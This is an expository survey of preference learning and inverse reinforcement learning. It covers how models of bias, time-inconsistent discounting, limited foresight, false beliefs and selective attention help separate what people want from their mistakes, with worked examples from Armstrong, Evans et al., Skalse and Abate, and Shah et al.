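People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, usually with only a small piece of a model in mind, such as "he's being silly" or "you won't get a promotion with that attitude." Armstrong calls these pieces model fragments and proposes to build the definition of preference from them. People also hold fragments about themselves, and fragments can contradict one another.

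One way to find a fragment is to look directly at the person's internal processes. Another is to watch for surprise and regret (the emotion, not the shortfall in reward defined earlier), which suggest a gap between what the person's model predicted and what happened. Suppose Alice calls, and Bob turns over the one hand that beats hers. If she trusted her cards and wanted the money, she should be surprised and dismayed. If she expected to lose and wanted to, she should be neither. Unlike the call itself, her reaction distinguishes the two explanations, as long as she isn't acting.

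A person's own account of their preferences is also evidence, if the circumstances favour honesty. Armstrong contrasts a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer with a worker in an insecure job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. Trusting the first person's account more is a normative assumption.

The most important fragments are partial preferences. In Armstrong's original definition, a partial preference exists within a person's mental model and compares two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and "this is much worse if there are witnesses around". Each also has a weight representing how strongly the person feels. Armstrong acknowledges that calling these comparisons preferences is a choice that nothing in the world compels us to make.

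The definition compared only two situations at a time, so it couldn't express "the more people smile, the better the world is". *Toy model piece 1* replaced the pair with an ordering that can rank any number of situations and leave others unranked. It then scored the ranked situations by spacing them evenly around zero, so that otherwise identical worlds with one, two and three people smiling score −2, 0 and 2. A reader pointed out that if someone ranks some comfortable worlds against each other, and separately ranks some worlds in which they live in extreme poverty, each group averages zero, as if comfort and poverty were equally good.

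The same difficulty appears in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies the whole procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot answers each question about its preferences in several wordings, and the method averages the weights and combines them into one utility function (a rule that scores whole outcomes). But the robot has no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and one on the floor. The method therefore gives the two groups the same average and rates some positions on the belt as good, although the robot has only complaints about the belt. In both examples, the method fills a gap in the agent's preferences with a number the designer chose.

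The answers themselves also have problems. The questions have to be simple and ordinary, because a leading or elaborate question can create a preference that didn't exist before. As a reader of the robot example noted, people also have trouble using a consistent scale for things that differ enormously in importance, and may not realise it. A method that takes survey answers at face value would treat these errors as part of what people want.

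### Telling a bias from a taste

The chocolate experiment on anchoring, in which people's social security numbers affected what they would pay, is a clear test case for this approach. *Three anchorings* compares it with two imagined variations, one where the seller is either polite or very rude and one where the chocolate is either delicious or disgusting. All three cases have the same form, since changing one detail changes what people would pay. But almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the flavour a preference, while people would disagree about the rude seller. The broad agreement about the number and the flavour suggests that people use similar models of one another, which a machine might be able to learn.

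It would not learn the difference from prices alone. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a hypothetical person bids for chocolate. Before each bid, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The person bids as follows.

| Number mentioned | Bid for "sweet" chocolate | Bid for "sour" chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
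| 0 | €30 | €20 |

Perhaps the person values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and a number they have just heard pushes each bid up or down by €10. Perhaps they have the same tastes and no bias, but get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to that number. Or they may prefer dark chocolate, valuing it at €40 and milk at €30, while the pleasant word "sweet" adds €10 and the unpleasant word "sour" takes €10 off. Combining such possibilities gives six explanations with the same bids. Choosing one of them takes log2(6), or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't contain.

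*Anchoring vs taste* shows how examining the process behind a decision could supply the missing information. In its example, a person watches a film scene and then names a price for a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar, which does or doesn't contain nuts. The person pays £1 if the wheel lands on the low number or the bar has no nuts, and £3 if the wheel lands on the high number or the bar has nuts.

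The person has two parts, a modeller and an assessor, and both receive the film as input. The modeller selects what it treats as relevant and passes a question to the assessor, which returns a price. After the wheel scene, the question is what a bar of chocolate is worth. After the other scene, the question also specifies whether the bar has nuts. The number on the wheel still affects the price because the assessor receives it too.

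The example then adds the normative assumption that anything the modeller leaves out of its question is irrelevant to the person's reward function. Under this assumption, the effect of the wheel is a bias and the effect of the nuts is most likely a taste. The assumption could also settle the case of the rude seller, though the answer would depend on the person. The effect of the rudeness would be a preference for someone whose question to the assessor includes the seller's manners, and a bias for someone whose question leaves them out.

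A second agent pays the same prices, but its modeller passes the number along and leaves out the nuts. Under the same assumption, this agent cares about the number on the wheel and has an irrational bias about nuts. Armstrong accepts this conclusion, though he wouldn't call such an agent human. The pair clearly shows that two agents can act alike and want different things. It is weaker evidence about people, because nobody has shown that a human brain contains a modeller and an assessor that divide the work in this way.

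### How many examples a machine would need

If people have to supply the assumptions, a practical question is how many. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples are enough, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". Once the machine has a rough concept of a preference, it can learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels.

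In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring works much like a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. A machine might then sort the labelled examples correctly but go badly wrong on everything else. *What are biases anyway* adds that "bias" covers many different kinds of thing. This makes it harder to define preferences as what people would choose without their biases, because that definition is circular unless the biases can be identified independently.

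More reading would not necessarily help the machine. Armstrong's example is a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A human reader asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how far he was exaggerating. Answering these questions requires an understanding of people's beliefs and motives, which the machine was supposed to get from reading. Without that understanding, it can predict that people will write such sentences without learning anything about what they want.

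A reader, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to be more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences. If a person wants the same things in both cases, a difference between their actions and what they approve of is a sign of bias. Martin expected this comparison to reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but not to zero.

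Language models have since made the optimistic scenario more plausible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that by imitating human text, these models seem to learn how people use evaluative words, and can often apply them in the right contexts. The model that flagged biased judgements for Horter and colleagues needed only 20 labelled examples of each bias, but those biases already had names and a large literature. In the pessimistic scenario, models fail in cases that nobody has labelled or written about, and success with well-known biases doesn't rule that out.

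### Is there a preference to find?

One objection to this approach is that no part of the algorithm may correspond to a preference. A reader of Armstrong's work gave the example of a program with parameters a, b, c and d. The preference might be some function f(a, b, c, d) that the program never computes and that exists only in the minds of onlookers. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but replied that some interpretations may be clearer or more useful than others.

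Alice's program illustrates the objection because it has no variable for wanting to win. The closest thing is the direction of an inequality, which is meaningful only if P_win is interpreted correctly. A preference can therefore depend on several parts of the algorithm without being any one of them. Such a preference is harder to find, but two people who behave the same way can still have different preferences, which is all the proposal requires.

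A more radical objection is that preferences are not in the agent at all. Armstrong takes this view himself in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, which treats having a preference as an interpretation that observers choose for some purpose. People instinctively interpret each other in similar ways, so the interpretation feels like a fact about the world. Armstrong was replying to a reader called Veedrac, who compared preferences to temperature. Some things really are hotter than others, whether we choose a scale that gives hotter things higher numbers or lower ones. Likewise, Veedrac argued, people really do like some things more than others, and an observer who fully understood the mind would see this.

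Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us. He thought it was enough that humans can find them using empathy and reflection, and that the task is to give a machine the same ability. The disagreement depends on whether liking something is an objective fact about a person. Even if it is, Veedrac's argument doesn't settle what a machine should satisfy. The addict may like the drug, crave it and wish to be free of it, and all three could be facts about the addict's mind. Choosing one of them as the preference would still require a normative assumption.

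Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different problem: a person may have no single reward function. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better and yet not regard the two as equal. If the options were equal, a small improvement to one, such as a free flight, should decide the choice, but it may not. A reward function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It also has trouble accounting for keeping a promise, unless the description of the present state includes that the person made one.

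One proposed model divides decisions into three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately under different concepts, such as freedom and security. Next, they weigh these evaluations against each other, which produces a ranking that may have gaps. Finally, they choose an action that approximately fits the ranking. People can skip stages when they act from habit.

In this model, a person constructs a preference partway through the decision, based on their evaluations. This undermines the search for one fixed reward function, but it supports looking inside the decision, because the choice alone does not show which values the person weighed or whether their ranking had a gap. Armstrong also accepts that human preferences are contradictory and incomplete, but he still wants to combine them into a single utility function, mainly because he expects such a function to stay stable when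 an agent modifies itself. His argument supports building such a function for a machine, but it is not evidence that people already have one.

### Inferring values from other values

If people construct some preferences from others, a machine could use that structure to infer preferences that it has never seen anyone act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a cousin of the French president. De Font-Reaulx has never met this person or seen them near a scorpion, but he is confident that they would not want one in their bedroom tonight, because he can assume that they value their health and know that scorpions sting.

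His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), where the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x and its alternative if o happens, minus the same quantity if o doesn't happen, using the person's own probability estimates. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She thinks her risk is 5% with a vaccination and 20% without one, and she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake. The vaccination is then worth (0.05 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.5 to her. If she thought she was immune, she would put both risks at zero, and the vaccination would be worth 0 to her.

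De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL could miss this structure. An algorithm given data on Miriam getting vaccinated might infer that vaccination is rewarding in itself. A machine acting on that inference would keep offering her injections even after she found a better way to avoid the flu. The criticism applies mainly when the algorithm's description of the world leaves out the flu. In the grid with the rug, IRL separates the reward at the goal from the value of a step towards it, because the goal is one of the states.

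Inferring one value from another also requires knowing the person's beliefs. Miriam might get vaccinated only because her employer insists on it, and then her choice shows little about how she feels about the flu. If Sotala is right that people come to value things for their own sake because those things once led to rewards, someone who took up running for their health may still value it after learning that it no longer helps. An algorithm that derived the value of running from its expected effect on health would then underestimate how much this person values it.

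The formula cannot resolve how to treat preferences based on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it barely affects their health. He asks whether a machine should help them smoke, but leaves the question open. Armstrong's proposal would answer it by looking for the underlying preference. In his example, someone wants to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to make them happy and respected. If they are wrong about that, the machine should treat happiness and respect as the preferences and steer them away from the relationship.

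## Models of biased, mistaken and limited planning

To find the preference behind a mistaken choice, an algorithm needs a precise account of the mistake. The most direct approach is to write a planner that makes a particular kind of mistake, leave the size of the mistake as an unknown parameter, and have the algorithm infer that parameter together with the reward function. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe called the general method Bayesian inverse planning. It starts with a model of how goals and beliefs produce actions, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goals and beliefs from the actions.

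In symbols, with R for the reward function and θ for the planner's settings,

P(R, θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, θ) · P(R, θ).

The algorithm runs the planner with each combination of reward function and settings, calculates how probable the observed actions would be, and multiplies this by the combination's prior probability. If two combinations make the actions equally probable, their relative odds stay where the designer set them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore still applies. The method gives an answer because the designer has excluded most planner-reward pairs, including the reversed and indifferent ones, and because the remaining flaws often produce recognisable patterns of behaviour.

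### Plans that change as a reward gets closer

People usually give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward r counts for

r / (1 + k·delay),

where k controls how quickly the weight falls. Suppose k is 1 and someone can have a reward of 5 in three steps or a reward of 10 in six. The smaller reward counts for 5/4 = 1.25 and the larger for 10/7 = 1.43, so the person plans to hold out for the larger one. Three steps later, the smaller reward is available immediately and counts for 5, while the larger is still three steps away and counts for 10/4 = 2.5. The person now takes the smaller reward, although neither reward has changed.

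Most IRL algorithms assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for each step of delay. The larger reward in the example would then always be worth 2γ³ times as much as the smaller one, so the person would never switch. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals. It also cites many experiments in which people reverse their choices, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

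A discount function doesn't specify what people expect of themselves. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, distinguished between a naive planner, who assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they do now, and a sophisticated planner, who foresees the change of mind. Both choose by the Boltzmann formula, and both value an action a in state s, taken d steps from now, as

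V(s, a, d) = r(s, a) / (1 + k·d) + (expected value of the actions that follow, starting at delay d + 1).

Naive and sophisticated planners differ in which later actions they expect. The naive planner predicts each later choice using that choice's delay from the present, while the sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero, because it will be zero when the planner makes the choice.

The paper's gridworld is a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one walk, someone sets off along the shortest path to the café, reaches the farther doughnut branch on the way, and goes in. A naive planner who prefers the café would do this. Without such a bias, someone who preferred the café would have kept walking, and someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch. In the other walk, someone takes a longer route to the café that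 keeps away from the doughnuts, as a sophisticated planner might.

In the earlier example, the doughnuts are three steps away with a reward of 5, and the café is three steps beyond them. With k = 1 and no noise, a naive planner sets off for the café and then stops for the doughnuts only if the café is worth between 8.75 and 20. Below that range the doughnuts look better from the start, and above it the planner walks past them. At k = 0.1, the range shrinks to between 6.15 and 6.5. With k = 1 again, a sophisticated planner whose detour adds two steps takes it only if the café is worth more than 11.25, and above 20 it doesn't need the detour. Observing one walk therefore restricts the possible combinations of k and the rewards without determining them separately.

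An algorithm that assumes noisy optimality cannot represent temptation. It can explain the first walk only by inferring that the person chooses very erratically, and it must also treat the detour as an error. Evans and colleagues then considered three walks by one person, who ended up with doughnuts twice and took the detour to the café once. Using a model without time inconsistency, they inferred that the person prefers doughnuts and that the café walk was noise, so the model's predictions about future walks were vague. Their own model gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and this rose when they assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy behaviour.

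The detour changes the conclusion because people who simply like doughnuts have no reason to go out of their way to avoid a doughnut shop. Making an effort to remove an option from one's own future is therefore evidence that a person expects to lapse. The method is limited, however, because naive planners never take such precautions and can be identified only when they set off towards one thing and then take another.

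Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's own. They showed 120 people one of the two walks after two earlier ones that suggested a preference for the café, and asked them to rate four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for the first walk, and avoiding temptation scored highest for the second. Another 50 people saw the three walks together, and 54% of them judged that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is consistent with both the model's 59% and an even split. It suggests that people don't simply count choices, but it is weaker evidence that they reason as the model does.

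### A gym membership with two explanations

An observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may still be unable to work out what is best for them. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, the person can either go home or exercise and enjoy the benefits one step later. The first row below uses their rewards, and the second uses different rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Going home always earns 0, and k is 1.

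| Person | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Value of buying, before the purchase | Value of exercising, after the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If both are naive planners who value each action by the plan that looks best at the time, both buy the membership and then go home. The differences in value between their options are also the same, so the Boltzmann formula gives both people the same probabilities at every β. Without discounting, however, exercising adds 14 to the first person's total and takes 1 from the second's, so the first should exercise and the second should go home.

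Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in any way other than exponentially, their behaviour in an environment usually doesn't determine their rewards well enough to identify the best policy for them. Changing the environment can help identify their rewards. If the benefits of exercise came immediately, the first person would value a session at −16 + 30 = 14 and go, while the second would still stay away.

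### When a belief and a want explain the same act

In another version of the restaurant neighbourhood, the noodle shop is closed and the walker may not know it. The walker could also have taken the long route to the café because they went for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. Roughly, their decision to set out depends on the probability they assign to the shop being open multiplied by the reward for noodles. A 90% belief and a reward of 6 give 5.4, as do a 60% belief and a reward of 9. If the walker is sure that the shop is closed, we can't tell from the walk how much they like noodles.

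New information can separate what a person believes from what they want. Someone taking a longer route to get noodles will change course on learning that the noodle shop is closed, while someone taking it to avoid doughnuts will still go the long way.

Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of the two walks without telling them what the walker knew or had chosen before. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the participants', and both rankings put false beliefs and ordinary preferences ahead of temptation. According to the researchers, this is because temptation can explain a walk only for a narrow range of rewards, as in the calculation above, while a false belief can explain it for many.

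Economists have studied the same difficulty in models of dynamic discrete choice, which infer what people want from a series of decisions. Rawat and Rust's survey treats behaviour as the result of a reward function, a discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to, and explains why these three can't be inferred from behaviour. For the corridor with three cells and two moves, a complete record of behaviour contains three independent probabilities, but Rawat and Rust count 22 unknowns in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor.

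The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The researcher can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happens and solve for the rewards, given some further restrictions. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and note that IRL methods that never estimate beliefs still make it implicitly. It would mean that the late-starting student knows how long papers take, so the only explanation left would be that the student doesn't mind missing deadlines.

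### Known rewards in tennis and the laboratory

Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is not in doubt. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies professional players, who presumably serve to win. It uses a public database of matches to estimate how serving to the receiver's left, right or body affects the chance of winning a point, and then calculates the best serving strategy. This strategy would have raised Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, provided that Djokovic didn't adapt. Small advantages add up under tennis scoring, so raising a player's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises their chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

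To find out why players fell short, Anderson and colleagues fitted three planning models, which respectively maximised the chance of winning the current serve, the current point and the whole game. The model that maximised the chance of winning the point fitted best in most cases. Given the beliefs this model attributed to the players, their serves were close to optimal. The researchers therefore concluded that the players fell short mainly because of mistaken beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, rather than an inability to optimise.

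That conclusion depends on how far ahead players are assumed to plan. When the researchers assumed that players looked ahead to the end of the game, the inferred beliefs became too pessimistic to match the real outcomes. Different combinations of foresight and belief can therefore explain the same choices, even when the reward is known. The size of the errors is also open to dispute. Anderson and colleagues report that a 2023 study of nearly 500,000 serves supported the older finding that players win equally often in each direction, as they should if they choose well.

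Asking players about their aims doesn't necessarily help. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compared college players' stated targets with the centres of their actual serves and with the best target for each player's accuracy. The stated targets were too aggressive, but the actual serves centred much closer to the best targets. An observer who relied on the stated targets would have overestimated the mistake in how the players actually served.

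Laboratory experiments can control both payments and information. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which students saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and had to say which cage the balls came from. The students knew what each cage contained and the odds that it would be selected. In one experiment, 79 students earned $20 for each correct answer in three randomly selected rounds and received no feedback during the experiment.

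Suppose cage A is two-thirds red balls, cage B is half red, and a die roll selects A one time in three. If four of six balls drawn from the selected cage are red, Bayes' rule puts the probability of A at 41%, so B is the better guess. Someone who ignores the die would put it at 58% and choose A. If five are red, the correct probability is 58%, but someone who relies too heavily on the die may still choose B. Using both samples therefore distinguishes a careful reasoner from people with either bias.

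Mu and colleagues found people of each kind. On average, though, the students' chance of choosing correctly was more than 96% of the best achievable. Given the payments, it is reasonable to attribute the remaining errors to beliefs, because few students would prefer cage A for its own sake. A household robot can't be as sure what its owner is trying to achieve. Rawat and Rust observe that there is still little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, or on telling whether such people have wrong beliefs or can't optimise.

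### Looking only a few steps ahead

People also plan imperfectly because they can't think through every consequence. The simplest model of this gives full weight to rewards within n steps and none to anything later. Skalse and Abate write this limit as a discount function, so their result about unidentifiable policies also applies to it.

Limited foresight can produce reversals, but not necessarily in the same direction as temptation. In the earlier example, a reward of 5 is three steps away and a reward of 10 is three steps beyond it. Someone who looks four steps ahead can't see the 10, so they set off for the 5. Two steps later the 10 comes into view, and they walk past the smaller reward to reach it. The hyperbolic discounter did the opposite, starting out wanting the 10 but settling for the 5. An observer who saw only which reward each person took would miss this difference, and might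 conclude that the 10 appealed more to the person who hadn't planned for it.

A single value of n is probably too simple, because earlier experiments suggest that people look less far ahead under time pressure and stop exploring a line of action that begins with a large loss. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planning depth vary from moment to moment. They started from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy to imitate people and a second network to distinguish the imitation from real human behavior. It derives a reward function from the second network. Their version trains several policies on one shared reward function. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network, the router, sets how much weight each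 policy gets in each state.

The data came from two simulated tasks, in which 52 people crossed a road on foot and 47 overtook cars on a highway. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's actual action in episodes held out from training.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, with no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
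| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Planning depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Planning depth varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight improved the predictions, and letting it vary with the state improved them further. The model whose depth varies between episodes has as many parameters as the state-dependent one but scored lower, which suggests that the timing of the changes matters. Direct imitation still predicted best, so predictive accuracy alone can't justify the added planner, but this is not an objection to a model that aims to recover what people want.

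The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. Rewards from the new and standard methods had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Rewards from repeated runs of the new method were only slightly more correlated with one another, at about 0.80 and 0.87. In these tasks, a more realistic model of planning predicted people's actions better but did not lead to very different conclusions about what they want.

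Both methods partly separated what people wanted from what they did. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, based on where the person was and how close the traffic was. The learned reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten, but participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. This is consistent with people wanting to cross but waiting because of the cars.

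If planning depth is a real feature of a person, it should relate to other measurements of that person. The evidence for this is weak. People whose inferred depth varied less tended to be more anxious (r = −0.30), but this correlation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task score. More impulsive drivers tended to increase their depth more near other vehicles (r = 0.42 after the same adjustment). However, retraining the model gave quite different values for this increase, and the corresponding result for pedestrians was not significant.

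### Noticing only part of the scene

A driver may plan well and still skid because the plan left out the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled a driver who pays attention to some of the objects in a scene, makes the best plan for that simplified scene, and then carries it out in the real one. The driver chooses a set of objects C with probability proportional to the exponential of

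(expected reward of the resulting plan in the real scene) − (number of objects in C) + Σ λ·(number of objects of each type in C).

The second term measures the mental effort of keeping track of objects. The weights λ represent habits of attention, so a driver with a negative weight for ice tends to overlook it.

In the paper's small gridworld, reaching the goal earns 100 points. Hitting a cone loses 10 points, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive. Ice carries no penalty itself, but the car has a 40% chance of slipping sideways on it. With an ice weight of −10, noticing a patch is worthwhile only if it saves more than about 11 points, 10 for the habit and 1 for the mental effort. A possible slip into cones loses at most 4 points on average, too few to make noticing the ice worthwhile. A possible slip into parked cars can lose about 80, including the lost chance of reaching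 the goal. In the paper's example, a driver with this weight crosses one ice patch and avoids another, while a driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

To test whether these weights can be inferred from behaviour, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights and recorded 125 drives by each. The algorithm recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less well. Overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that most drivers notice it whatever their habits, so their driving provides little evidence of those habits.

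The researchers also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain the same driving as the pursuit of an unusual reward. They simulated 100 drives by someone who tended to overlook ice and notice cones. They gave the IRL algorithm the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, or on ice between cones. It could also adjust β, the discount rate and a rate of purely random moves. Even the best fit was poor. The simulated driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed mainly the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

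This test covered only a small family of reward functions, so it doesn't prove that no reward function would work. A separate reward for every move in every cell, set by the logarithm method from the earlier section, could at least reproduce how often the driver makes each move in each cell. But that reward function would only copy the driving, so it couldn't predict what the driver will do on a road with ice in different places, whereas an attention weight can.

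Banerjee and colleagues then applied the method to ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers, each with different habits of attention to the movement of other vehicles, and recovered those habits from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving each. The surrounding cars followed recorded human routes, but the attention model generated the simulated drivers' behaviour. The result therefore shows that the calculation is feasible in realistic traffic, but does not show that real drivers work this way. The researchers also gave the algorithm the rewards in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 study in which Hoiles and colleagues analysed YouTube comments and tried to infer rewards and the cost of attention together.

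### Who decides that a setting is a bias?

In all these models, the designer decides what counts as a bias by putting a setting in the planner rather than the reward function. This choice can be arbitrary. In the attention formula, a driver with an ice weight of −10 and a mental effort of 1 point per object behaves exactly like a driver with no bias for whom keeping track of each ice patch takes 11 points of effort, so no amount of driving data could distinguish them within this model. Yet a warning could help the first driver, who has a bad habit, and might annoy the second, who has decided, perhaps sensibly, that minor risks aren't worth the concentration.

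False beliefs are the least controversial case because facts outside the person can show that the beliefs are wrong. If the noodle shop is closed, a walker who wants noodles would presumably like to know. The designer still assumes that people want to act on true beliefs, but few people would object to that.

There is no comparable fact about how much someone should care about next week. Evans and colleagues treat the rewards before discounting as the person's preferences, so they attribute all impatience to the planner. Another designer could infer the same k from the same walks, treat some of the impatience as a preference, and give different advice.

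One possible standard is consistency over time. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which concerns systems with a duty to act in someone's interests, treats time inconsistency as a form of irrationality and suggests that an adviser could help by correcting it. But consistency doesn't determine which correction to make. The person who wants to be fit would be consistent whether they joined the gym and exercised or never joined at all. Skalse and Abate note that once preferences change over time, it is no longer clear what makes one policy better than another.

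Consistent impatience also doesn't count as a bias under the consistency standard. Suppose someone has the same gym rewards but discounts exponentially, halving the weight of a reward with each step. Joining and exercising is then worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, so this person stays at home and never changes their mind. They get no more exercise than the person who bought the membership and went home, but the standard classifies only that person's impatience as a bias rather than a taste.

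A designer can correct only the flaws that the model includes. If the student's late starts come from a forecasting error and the model allows only for impatience, the algorithm will attribute them to impatience. This is one reason some researchers have tried training neural networks to learn the planner from data.

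## Learning the decision process from data, and the cost of getting it wrong

An algorithm could try to learn from examples how a person plans, instead of relying on a designer to list the person's flaws. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training a neural network to turn reward functions into behaviour, mistakes included, and then using it to infer rewards from new behaviour. Because behaviour alone can't determine both the planning process and the reward function, they looked for a small set of assumptions that would make the problem solvable.

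Their first assumption is that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so thousands of small tasks provide evidence about one planner. In practice, a single network must fit the behaviour in every task, with a small penalty on large weights to keep it simple. Shah told Filan in an interview that he couldn't define "the same way" formally, because a planner with a separate rule for every environment is technically still one planner. He and his co-authors conceded that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

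This assumption doesn't rule out a demonstrator who minimises the opposite rewards in every task, so the researchers also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the algorithm is given the demonstrator's rewards for some of the tasks. Filan suggested that experimenters could sometimes know these rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so under standard expected utility theory they are worth exactly twice as much as one.

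### A planner that works in both directions

Value iteration is a standard way to calculate the best policy in a gridworld. Each round sets every cell's value to the reward there plus the highest expected value reachable in one move. After ten rounds, the values reflect rewards up to about ten moves away. A value iteration network has the same structure, but adjustable weights replace the fixed numbers that describe where each move leads. If the demonstrator is overconfident, for example, the network can learn weights under which moves hardly ever slip.

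The network is also differentiable, which means a computer can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted behaviour, and can adjust either to fit what the demonstrator did. It can adjust the weights with the rewards fixed to train the planner, or adjust the rewards with the weights fixed to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

Algorithm 1 trains the planner on tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards, so it trains the planner to copy a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make a rough estimate of the demonstrator's rewards. It then adjusts the planner's weights and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrator's behaviour. During this last stage, only the starting point keeps the planner near optimality. Filan suggested instead penalising any movement away from the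 weights learned from the optimal agent, and Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The tests used random 14-by-14 gridworlds in which seven cells carried a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Six of the twelve demonstrators always took the action they judged best. One was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), one looked only a few steps ahead, one overestimated the chance that a move would succeed, and one underestimated it. The other six planned in the same ways but chose by the Boltzmann formula.

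The researchers used 8,000 demonstrations for each test, each a complete policy for one grid. Algorithm 1 received the rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received no rewards, but it also trained on 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to copy either an optimal or a Boltzmann agent, then inferred rewards without adjusting the planner further. They scored each inferred reward function by finding the optimal policy for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that policy earned.

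| How the algorithm models the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with Boltzmann noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that copies an optimal agent | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that copies a Boltzmann agent | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts near optimality) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

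Both learning algorithms beat both fixed networks on average. But Algorithm 2 barely beat the optimal network on the six demonstrators without noise, even though five of them were biased. Its advantage came from the noisy demonstrators, where it did about as well as the Boltzmann network. It seems to have learned mainly how random each demonstrator was, which a much simpler model with an adjustable β might also have learned.

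Algorithm 1 provides better evidence that a network can learn a bias. For the noisy naive and sophisticated discounters, its rewards earned 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann network. For the optimal demonstrator, they earned 86.9%. One likely reason for the lower figure is that optimal behaviour shows only which action is best, while how often a noisy demonstrator chooses each action also shows how much better it is.

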